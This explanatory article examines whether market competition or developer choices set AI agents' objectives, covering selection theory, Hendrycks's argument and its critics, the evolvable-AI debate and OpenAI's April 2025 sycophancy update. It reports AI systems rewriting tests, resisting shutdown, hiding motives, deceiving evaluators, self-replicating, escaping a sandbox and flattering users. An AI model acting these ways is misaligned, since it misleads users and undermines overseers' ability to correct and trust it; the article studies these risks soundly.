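# Whether developers or markets set the objectives of AI agents

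## How a market could shape what an AI agent aims at

An AI agent is software that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Most current agents combine a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. The *developer* is the company that trains the model and decides which version to release. The *operator*, sometimes called the deployer, is the business or person who uses the model in a product and writes its standing instructions. One company is often both.

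Developers and operators compete for customers, and AI safety researchers ask whether this competition favours *maximizing agents*, which keep trying to increase some measure and have no level at which they stop. A *bounded agent* stops at a good-enough result, or stays within set limits on effort, resources or scope. An agent told to find a flight under 400 dollars is finished when it finds one, while an agent told to find the cheapest possible flight could keep searching indefinitely, since something cheaper might always turn up. If customers switch from bounded agents to maximizing ones, competition could make maximizing agents more common even if no developer wanted that.

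A market could shape an agent's aims in two ways. Under *direct selection*, agents persist, multiply or disappear according to their market results, and no person chooses among them. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will shape AI systems. Under *selection through developers*, competition rewards or punishes companies, and people in those companies decide how to change their agents. The practical difference is large because people can choose differently if a law or a customer gives them a reason.

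### What "objective" can mean

An agent's objective is whatever its behaviour is directed at. But people use the word for a score, a sentence in a prompt or a disposition, and different people control these.

A developer first trains a model on general text and then *fine-tunes* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of material suited to the job, such as conversations in which a human expert wrote the replies. Much of the later training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the *reward signal*. It can come from a simple check, such as whether code passes its tests. Where no simple check exists, developers often train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict a score, such as the chance that a user will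 like a reply, and then use those predictions to train the first model. The developer picks the reward signal, but users influence it whenever their ratings or clicks feed into the score.

The operator mostly sets the goal in an agent's written instructions, such as "resolve the customer's complaint" or "maximize this shop's profit," and can swap one for the other in a minute without changing the model. Users add their own requests. The developer limits both through usage rules and by training the model to refuse certain instructions.

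The learned tendency is what the model's behaviour is directed at across many situations, including ones that never came up in training. Developers don't write it directly. They shape it through the reward and the training material, can discover what it is only by testing, and may find that it differs from what they intended. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to write sound code or to rewrite the tests. Rewriting the tests is an example of *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward signal in a way its designers did not want.

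Maximization in one of these senses does not imply maximization in the others. A reinforcement-learning algorithm tries to maximize reward, but the model it trains may have bounded goals if the reward gives full marks for solving a task and deducts marks for every further step. Conversely, a model that has not learned to value profit may still pursue it extensively if an operator instructs it to earn as much money as possible.

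Market results can shape an agent's aims through the reward, if the developer trains on clicks, purchases or return visits, or through the instructions, if an operator under commercial pressure includes a profit goal. They can also have an effect after training, when the developer chooses which version to release. Companies rely heavily on the *A/B test* for that choice, a trial that assigns users at random to different versions and compares the results. The test usually compares versions on a *proxy metric*, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, such as return visits for benefit to the user. The proxy is often reasonable at first but becomes less accurate as a company optimizes for it, because people may return to a product because it is useful or because it is hard to stop using.

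### What selection requires

The idea that markets "select" agents is borrowed from biology, where the conditions for selection are fairly exact. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) reviews the standard formulations. The most cited, from the biologist Richard Lewontin, requires that individuals in a population differ in their traits, that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and that different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

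Two of Godfrey-Smith's refinements are relevant to software. The first is that variation need not be random, so selection is not ruled out when engineers design new versions on purpose. But he adds that when variation is already directed towards what works, selection may explain less of the result, because whatever directed the variation explains much of it. The second concerns a population in which one type dies of disease faster than another and none reproduce. The mix of types changes, but he is inclined to deny that this culling alone is evolution by natural selection, because nothing has passed to a new generation.

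Selection among individual running agents mostly stops at culling. An operator may run a hundred agents with different instructions and shut down the ones that bring in no money. Inheritance would be easy because software can be copied almost perfectly, but ordinarily a person or a company does the copying. Full direct selection would require an agent's earnings to pay for further copies of it, with nobody choosing which agent to copy. If earnings pay only to keep the agent itself running, some agents survive longer than others, but none reproduce.

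Model versions, considered as products, fit Lewontin's conditions for natural selection better, and can meet all of them. Versions differ, each one inherits training data, methods and sometimes the trained model itself from its predecessor, and some get far more users than others. However, the market result affects the next version only through a decision by the developer.

Companies vary and fail at different rates, but they seldom reproduce, so economists have used imitation as a substitute for heredity. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, named imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter later built a theory on this basis, which Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) describe as applying the concepts of variation, replication and selection to firms.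 On this view, a practice such as training on user ratings can spread because developers copy what seemed to work for others, and their agents change as a result. Writers on the evolution of AI distinguish a *breeder* scenario, in which people set the criteria and control copying, from an *ecosystem* scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. Godfrey-Smith remarks that the distinction between artificial and natural selection has no theoretical importance within biology. However, it matters a great deal to the question of who sets an agent's objective.

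### The economists' version of the argument

Economic theory has long assumed that firms maximize profit, and critics have long replied that real managers do not. Alchian answered that motives might not matter. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where travellers will still be moving later, though none of them chose wisely. Similarly, firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were thinking. Milton Friedman made a stronger version of the argument in 1953. He held that a firm whose behaviour happens to agree with rational maximization will prosper and expand, while any other will lose resources, so an economist may treat firms as if they maximized their expected returns. If the same argument applied to AI, developers'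 intentions would not matter, because the surviving companies would be those whose agents behave as if they were built to maximize revenue.

Alchian's own text supports much less than this. He insisted that a firm needs positive profits to survive, not maximum profits, and that what counts is its position relative to its actual competitors, just as a race has a winner even if every runner loafs. A market in which all the agents are bounded can therefore stay that way for as long as nobody introduces another kind. Winter tested Friedman's stronger claim in a dissertation he finished in 1964. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that his simple models of an industry under selection showed the conclusion was sensitive to assumptions on several key issues that Friedman had not mentioned. He also points to a gulf inside large companies,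 where the profit motive is probably strongest at the top, while prices and output levels come from standard procedures and local problem-solving further down. Similarly, a company that wants as much profit as it can get may still sell an AI agent that stops when the job is done.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, derived nearly the opposite of Friedman's conclusion. In their model a firm's earnings fluctuate at random, the firm fails when its liquid capital reaches zero, and profit means the expected sum of discounted payouts to investors. Returns to extra capital diminish. Past some level *b\**, a dollar kept in the firm is worth less than a dollar paid out, so the profit-maximizing owner pays out everything above *b\**. Because the reserve can never grow beyond that level, a run of losses eventually wipes it out. An owner who pays out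 a steady amount below average earnings lets the reserve grow and has some chance of never failing. Such owners can find finance whenever the market rate of return is lower than the best their firms could offer, so after a long time practically all the survivors are firms that did not maximize profit. This result concerns the very long run, and Dutta and Radner allow that takeovers, which they leave out, might alter it. It also offers little comfort to anyone worried about maximizing agents, because the surviving firms accumulate reserves without limit.

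Friedman is partly right under other assumptions. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) modelled firms that can grow only from retained earnings, and found that under reasonable conditions only profit maximizers survive in the long run. The result no longer held once they added outside investors with differing expectations, because investors who misjudge a firm's prospects can keep a non-maximizing firm alive and may even grow wealthier. They also report Nelson and Winter's objection that the ranking of decision rules by profitability may change as market conditions change. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that where a few large firms have market power, a firm may gain by giving up some profit if its rivals lose more. Which firms survive therefore depends on who finances them, how much of their earnings they keep and what their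 competitors do, so these results don't establish a general law that competition produces maximizers.

### A growth race and a release decision

Some arithmetic gives a sense of the speeds involved. Suppose two designs of trading agent start with equal capital and reinvest everything they earn. The bounded design grows 8% a quarter and the maximizing design 10%. After *n* quarters the bounded design's share of their joint capital is

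1.08ⁿ / (1.08ⁿ + 1.10ⁿ)

This comes to about 41% after 20 quarters, or five years, and about 32% after 40 quarters. The share takes roughly 120 quarters, or thirty years, to fall to 10%. Meanwhile, the bounded design's capital grows nearly twenty-two-fold in the first ten years, and both designs survive by Alchian's test of positive profits.

The bounded design loses share faster when the gap in returns is wider. If it grew only 2% a quarter, its share would fall to about 18% after five years. Shorter rounds also speed up the change. If these returns were daily, 120 rounds would take four months. In Blume and Easley's model, survival depends on the return multiplied by the owner's discount factor, a number below one that measures patience and so determines how much the owner reinvests. An owner with a factor of 0.99 and a steady return of 8% (0.99 × 1.08 = 1.069) will eventually crowd out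 an owner with a factor of 0.97 and a return of 10% (0.97 × 1.10 = 1.067). Real markets are noisier than these calculations. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a special issue of a management journal, describes models by Carroll and Harrison in which competition among organizations takes a very long time to settle, and a weaker strategy that becomes established early often persists.

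Now suppose one developer runs both designs for its customers. Its staff compare them in a two-week A/B test, see that the maximizing design earns more, and replace every copy of the bounded one in the next release. The bounded design's share falls from half to zero in a day. The staff could also see the same result but notice that the maximizing design draws more complaints or takes risks they dislike, and put the bounded design everywhere instead. A developer's decision can favor either design, and it changes the mix faster than survival in the market does when the differences between designs are small.

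A developer who keeps choosing the design that earns less will eventually lose ground to competitors. But if that design earns 8% rather than 10%, this takes decades, which leaves room for other considerations. Measurement may put more immediate pressure on developers. A test on millions of users can detect a difference far too small to drive anyone out of business, and a company that acts on every such difference will move its agents towards the metric being tested much faster than competition alone would.

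### Four questions for any case

Distinguishing direct selection from selection through developers in a particular case requires knowing who proposes the variants, what ranks them, who decides which to keep, and how fast the process repeats.

Variants can come from engineers, operators who rewrite prompts, trial and error in training, or agents that edit their own instructions. Alchian distinguished the probability that a type appears from the probability that it survives once it has appeared, and this distinction is equally useful here. A market cannot spread a design that has not been produced, so a developer who never builds unbounded agents has decided much of what the market can select from before any customer sees the product.

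A developer can rank variants of an agent by profit, usage, user ratings, safety tests or staff opinion. The choice of measure is the most likely source of a push towards maximization. No level of clicks or revenue counts as enough, so a developer who ranks versions on one of these alone will always prefer the version that gets more. Ranking on several measures, and requiring every version to reach a minimum on some of them, can favour an agent that stops once it has achieved enough.

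People can have more or less control over which version of an AI agent stays in use. Sometimes a person compares the versions and picks one. Sometimes nobody chooses, and agents that cannot pay their costs stop running. An intermediate case is a rule written in advance, such as releasing whichever version has the higher rate of return visits. People are responsible for the rule and can repeal it, but nobody judges the individual case. A manager who always approves the top-ranked version does much the same thing as the rule, even if the decision is formally the manager's.

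Speed is an advantage in itself. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of two types of cell that each divide into two, one every day and the other every two days. The faster type multiplies by 2 each day and the slower type by about 1.41, so the faster type takes over. Similarly, a developer that retrains its agent every few hours can get ahead of one that retrains every few months, even if each round of training brings the same improvement. Shorter gaps between versions also leave less time to notice that an apparent improvement is reward hacking before the next version is released.

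## The dispute over whether AI systems are bred or naturally selected

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competing companies and armed forces will weaken their own safety measures to keep up with each other. He also argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concluded that the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish, even if some developers build agents that are not, because the selfish agents will outcompete the rest. Later writers on the subject have mostly been responding to him.

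Hendrycks calls an agent "selfish" if its behaviour helps it persist or spread at the expense of others, whatever it intends. This is different from maximizing a measure. A trading program may pursue profit without limit and never interfere when its owner switches it off. An agent may also resist shutdown even though its other aims are modest. But maximizing can lead to selfishness, since an agent with an unlimited goal has a reason to keep running.

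### Hendrycks's argument step by step

Hendrycks starts from ordinary business decisions. Companies hand tasks to AI agents because the agents are cheaper and faster than staff. At first people check the output, but after months without a correction they stop checking to save money. The instructions become vaguer, and the agents gain access to bank accounts and the power to hire. Careful companies tell their agents not to break the law, while careless ones tell them only not to get caught. An agent with the weaker limit can do everything the other can and more, so it earns more whenever an undetected offence would be profitable. Competitors then adopt the agent that earned more.

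Hendrycks maintains that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and unequal reproduction. Heredity is the least obvious of these for software. He counts any resemblance between a new system and an earlier one as heredity, even if it comes from reusing a dataset or imitating a rival's product. He gives the example of web browsers. Google's Chrome won users with features such as tabs and pop-up blocking, and Microsoft eventually gave up Internet Explorer for Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Since the companies did the copying, the premise that natural selection acts on AI requires only that companies imitate each other, and this selection happens through developers.

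Hendrycks supports the premise about selfishness largely with examples from animals. Male lions kill cubs that other males fathered, and cuckoos leave their eggs for other birds to raise. This behaviour directly affects how many offspring the animal leaves, and nobody inspects the offspring and rejects the aggressive ones. Developers and customers do inspect software, but Hendrycks expects them to inspect it badly or to find rejection too disruptive. An operator can easily retire an agent that does one isolated job but will hesitate to retire one that half the company's procedures depend on, so agents that are harder to remove last longer. An agent can also win customers by seeming more useful than it is. These mechanisms don't require an agent to copy itself, but they do require people to miss a bad trait or to notice it and keep the agent anyway.

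Hendrycks also cites the history of AI. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could read. Deep-learning systems learn their own internal rules, which are hard for engineers to inspect, and developers accepted that loss because the newer systems performed better. This is fair evidence that competition can weaken a safety property, but weak evidence that it makes systems selfish, since a system can be hard to inspect without doing anything to preserve itself.

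### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen replied in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, that such an extreme conclusion needed a formal model of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics. He wanted the model to include the fact that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He expects AI systems to evolve to please people as a result, at least for a while. Some customers may want ruthless agents, but Cowen doubts that most do, since most people do not look for ruthless employees.

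His second fact is that people can use *principal-agent contracts*, which pay workers according to results when the employer cannot observe their effort. In theory, such a contract can get the employer the best possible outcome if the worker is indifferent to risk. A worker who dislikes risk will do too little, but often still a fair amount. Cowen adds that if AI systems did no work at all, people might stop investing in them, and selection would then act against the systems that shirk.

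Hendrycks himself cites an equation that shows what Cowen's point about pleasing people changes. The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of successors a variant leaves, a bar marks an average, and Δz is the difference between a variant and its own successors. The covariance in the first term is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more successors. Suppose half of all agents are ruthless (*z* = 1) and half are docile (*z* = 0). If each ruthless agent leaves 1.2 successors and each docile one leaves 1.0, the covariance is 0.05, the average *w* is 1.1, and the ruthless share rises from 50% to about 54.5%. If customers dislike ruthless agents and each leaves only 0.8 successors, the share falls to about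 44.4%. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, and only the customers' preferences differ.

The second term covers changes between one version and the next. Suppose again that each ruthless agent leaves 1.2 successors, but that developers retrain half of those successors to be docile. The second term is then about −0.27, and the ruthless share drops from 50% to about 27% even though the market rewarded ruthlessness. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore requires that selfish agents leave more successors and that developers do not correct the next version enough to cancel the effect, neither of which the equation can establish.

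*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a formal model. It separates selection among existing models or agents, which it calls Darwinian, from learned improvements that later models inherit, which it calls Lamarckian after the biologist who believed that animals pass on acquired traits. It adds a third process, in which agents decide how much effort to spend searching for improvements. Only this third process takes some control of adaptation away from the developer.

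### Domesticated and feral AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that it must therefore produce selfish agents. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of *Darwinian spaces*, which treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. Evolving populations differ on several dimensions, such as how accurately their members copy themselves and how far an individual's success depends on its own features rather than on accident. In the clearest cases of natural selection, traits pass from a few parents to their offspring and change in small steps. AI development is far from this, because companies take ideas from competitors and from openly published models, so one system can inherit traits from many others, and engineers often replace a design wholesale.

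Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to how far intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers can partly predict what a change will do, and people then choose among the results. This choice has more influence than where the variants come from, because even random variants will develop in the direction the people selecting them want.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that selection acts on AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Dog breeding also meets all of Lewontin's conditions, but breeders have long killed dogs that attacked people, or refused to breed from them. Many breeds became meek and obedient as a result. Boudry and Friederich therefore call a population *domesticated* if people decide which members reproduce, and *feral*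 if it has escaped that control. By this test current AI is domesticated, since GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing in the wild.

A domesticated AI system can still be dangerous, because breeders select for whatever traits they want. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. The argument therefore offers only limited reassurance about maximizing agents. If a developer wants an agent that raises revenue without limit and picks the versions that do it best, the resulting agent will be both domesticated and maximizing.

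Boudry and Friederich deny that a ruthless market removes the breeder's influence. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, they argue, because passengers cared about safety, companies publicized their safety records, and regulators set standards. An airline that neglected security could lose its reputation or fail, and the legal settlements after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They make a similar argument about nuclear power. These examples show that competition can reward caution, but they depend on visible accidents, legal liability and regulation. A developer might never lose a sale over an AI agent that quietly overcharges strangers or slowly harms users who enjoy it.

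The two authors accept that AI differs from aircraft in its range of uses and in how little engineers understand about how it works. They answer that selection can be deliberate even when the mechanism is unknown, since animal and plant breeders selected for the traits they wanted for millennia without knowing about DNA. However, their own example of potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous shows that breeders can also get traits they did not intend.

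Boudry and Friederich concede much to Hendrycks. They would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist shutdown if those systems reproduced without supervision and competed for many generations. They also accept that an agent which was already selfish and understood how people were selecting it would try to hide its motives. But they reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. They leave aside *instrumental convergence*, the argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself and gather resources. An AI system could become dangerous in this way without any selection.

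Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, goes further and rejects biological metaphors for engineered systems, because engineers are responsible for what they build in a way that nobody is responsible for evolution. Her objection is strongest when a company attributes its own release decisions to the market.

### Breeders, ecosystems and how one could become the other

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They mean AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a breeder scenario from an ecosystem scenario, much as Boudry and Friederich distinguish domesticated from feral. Where selection arises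 from an open environment, Müller, Szathmáry and Steels expect cheating, parasitism and deception even among very simple replicators. One of their examples is Tierra, a computer simulation where parasites appeared among small programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

Their main concern is that the breeder scenario could turn into the ecosystem scenario, and Boudry quotes several of the paper's passages about this in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. One route is the spread of *open-weight* models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. These models are easy to copy and modify, and hobbyists, customers and competitors all select for different things. Another route is that agents take over more of the development process. The paper's example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified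 version, tests it, and uses the results to choose which agents to modify next. A third route is deception, because an agent that misleads people might gain abilities or access that allow it to copy itself with variations.

They also doubt that the comparison with farm animals is reassuring. Breeding cows for milk does not make them better at escaping, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and a more capable system may be better at deceiving its evaluators. Selection for a useful trait could then reduce developers' control over AI systems even if every developer wanted to keep that control.

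Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, found that selection for one trait also changed another in this way. They ran markets of twenty agents for 25 rounds of hard arithmetic. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent ran out of money, a program replaced it with one whose instructions were a reworded copy of those of one of the five most profitable agents. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other charged agents for each *token*, or piece of text, that they produced, whether or not their answers were right. Accuracy in that market fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. The agents never learned the payment rule and received no feedback.

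No agent in this experiment copied itself, so a company that automatically reused the prompts of its best-earning agents could get similar results. Boudry could fairly reply that any manager who looked at the answers would have changed the payment rule. The experiment also gives no evidence on whether ability and controllability are linked in the way accuracy and text length are. It shows, however, that a rule can select for a trait that the people who wrote it never mentioned, if nobody intervenes.

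Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want central human control over the copying of AI systems, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, calls for this control to be "absolute and complete". They oppose partial control because it selects for systems that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 1% of a population of self-copying agents can evade a removal tool half the time, while the tool catches 99% of the others. One sweep raises the evasive share of the survivors to about 34%. If the survivors copy themselves back to the original number, a second sweep raises it to about 96%. This calculation applies only if the survivors refill the population themselves. If a developer withdraws a faulty model and trains its replacement, the copies that escaped detection have no special influence on the new model.

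### Boudry's letter and the reply

Boudry replied in "Domesticated, not feral", a letter to PNAS published in July 2026, which he describes as a condensed version of his essay on the brooms. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be very dangerous but thinks the three authors overstate how close it is. In the essay he points out that human designers set the coding tests that determine which agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine have successors. He also denies that having many selectors creates an ecosystem. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced most crops and breeds, and varied tastes make it less likely that every lineage evolves towards the same selfish type.

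Boudry makes a similar reply about harmful selection by companies. Platforms may select AI systems for engagement, as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, but he attributes the resulting harm to a human desire for profit. This is a reasonable point about responsibility, but it also implies that selection under full human control can produce an agent that maximizes engagement.

Boudry notes that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. The comparison is of limited use because a chess program chooses moves on a board and cannot affect how people evaluate it. His better evidence is that AI companies retrain models that deceive people, and that models have scored better on alignment tests over time, a finding he takes from the writer Will Rinehart.

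In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that such tests are "phenotypic", meaning that they measure how a system behaves, not how it works inside, and so can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 runs, a test of 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it, while ten million runs in real use would produce about a hundred failures. Anyone who selects AI systems by their behaviour faces this problem, even with complete control over copying.

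Müller and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that the danger is near. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to, and in the other, language models exploited weaknesses in host computers to make unauthorized copies. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities make a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. They also invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.

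Boudry continued the exchange on his blog. In *What Does AI Want?*, he objects that the precautionary principle ignores the harm of forgoing a technology, and he blames the principle for avoidable deaths caused by opposition to nuclear power. He also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense, because deception helps an animal leave more offspring, whereas fooling people has no effect on a deployed model's future copies. That is right for a model that its developer never changes, but less clearly right if the developer trains the next version on users' ratings, because replies that win approval by misleading users can then shape what that version learns.

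Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though he thinks someone will probably release them eventually, by accident or out of malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. A reader replied that the distinction between domesticated and feral AI no longer held after OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in shows that agents can escape their developer's control for a time. To count as feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense, the agents would also have to control their own reproduction.

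### Developers who cannot afford to choose

Both sides of this exchange treat a developer's choice as the opposite of blind selection. Others think the difference matters less, because competition limits what a developer can choose. In a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that leads to much the same outcome whoever takes part. If one participant refuses its role, another takes over. In his main story, companies automate their management step by step because automated companies make deals faster. They end up trading mostly with each other and using up resources that people need to live, although no single company or AI system planned this.

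Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and states have served people partly because they depended on people's work, spending and cooperation. As AI replaces human workers and decision-makers, that dependence weakens, and people become less able to correct institutions that no longer serve them. Competition speeds up the replacement, because an organization that keeps people in roles where they are slower or more expensive than AI may fall behind.

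Neither argument depends on agents that copy themselves or are selfish. Both require only that companies adopt what works for their competitors. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that market competition can produce outcomes that none of the participants intended, and they again reply by citing the history of aviation and nuclear power. But regulators imposed safety rules on all airlines at once, so an airline that paid for safety did not lose business to one that refused, a protection that a developer acting alone does not have.

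Competition constrains a developer more when refusing market demands costs more. A company can survive for decades while earning slightly less than its rivals, and for longer if its investors are patient. The constraint is much tighter if customers can switch in a day, or if the company needs new funding every year and investors look mainly at growth. Critch's argument is therefore strong for some markets and weak for others.

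### Observations that would separate the positions

Hendrycks's view would gain support if a selfish trait, such as being hard to remove, spread across several companies' agents even though developers tested for it and tried to train it out. It would lose support if retrained versions showed less of the trait and kept their customers. Telling buyers what an agent does would test Cowen's point that pleasing people restrains ruthlessness. He would be right if buyers dropped an agent once they learned that it breaks rules, and wrong if they kept paying. The strongest evidence against Boudry and Friederich would be agents that grew steadily more resistant to shutdown even though the people selecting them wanted obedience and controlled every release.

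Observers would need a comparison group in each case. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a market without payments, in which a program removed agents at random. Average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, apparently in part because the model that reworded the instructions tended to make them more elaborate. The change was not statistically significant, but it shows how a trait might spread without a market advantage.

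The ecosystem scenario requires the most specific evidence. An agent would have to copy itself, and its copies would also have to meet Lewontin's conditions without a person choosing among them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check a deployed system for five properties: creating new instances on its own, keeping changes to its prompts or memory, generating variations, facing some selection pressure, and having access to outside tools or computers. They also want developers to record the ancestry of prompts, memories and model versions. Such records would show whether a person had approved each copy. If most copies of a spreading agent traced back to other agents rather than to people, that would strongly support Müller, Steels and Szathmáry.

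Critch's claim requires a different test, in which one company withdraws a profitable but harmful feature. If competitors soon offer the same feature and the company brings it back, the outcome did not depend on who made the decision. If the company keeps its customers without the feature, or a rule binding all competitors removes it for good, people still had a choice.

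## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that was released because users liked it

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that users in a trial had preferred, and withdrew it within days. The episode comes close to the test of Critch's claim, because a company withdrew a feature that customers rewarded, according to its own figures. The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default language model, and made it more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. According to Fortune, it also enthusiastically encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

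There are two detailed accounts of the episode. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the company trained the update and decided to release it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Both accounts give the same order of events, but they differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem before the release.

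### User ratings as a reward in training

OpenAI trains updates to GPT-4o partly by reinforcement learning, and scores each reply by combining several reward signals. According to OpenAI, the signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

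The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI does not explain what the primary signal measured.

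A signal can lose influence even if nobody alters it. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a share *w* of the total reward, the candid reply leads by

(1 − w)(0.8 − 0.6) + w(0.5 − 0.9) = 0.2 − 0.6w

The lead over the flattering reply is 0.2 when thumbs ratings have no weight and 0.08 when their weight is 20%. It disappears at one third, and at 40% the flattering reply is ahead by 0.04. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI gives no weights, but they show how a moderate change in weighting could cause a large change in behaviour. Once the flattering reply scores higher, every further round of training on similar prompts pushes the model towards flattery.

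OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also included changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users and fresher training data, and each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. A few days earlier, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that the teams who examined the update after its release found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

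User approval had apparently shaped GPT-4o well before April. In the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe a shift within OpenAI towards user feedback and away from professional evaluations of the chatbot's replies. A blog post by ziyunli with the same title quotes a later passage of the report. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they preferred. People involved in the training told the Journal that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. According to the report, engineers kept relying on user preferences for later updates because the model was so popular, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make it unsafe.

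### The trial, the testers' doubts and the release

User response also influenced which version OpenAI released. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, using slightly different recipes to improve its science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. Staff chose a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them with some users. One version, called HH internally, stood out. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

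OpenAI confirms only that the few users who received the update in the trial appeared to like it. It says its A/B tests generally look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The trial was a poor check on the fault in training because the training had also rewarded replies that earned a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both.

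Return visits probably affected only the choice among finished versions, since neither account indicates that they fed into the reward. A single choice like this has a limited effect. If the return rates of five versions vary at random around the same mean, following a bell curve, the highest will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above that mean. Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour much more because it adjusts the model repeatedly. But the effects of choosing among versions add up if a company does it often, and OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024.

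OpenAI had not always paid much attention to usage. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. He said this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible, told the Times that the team thought HH felt off and was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

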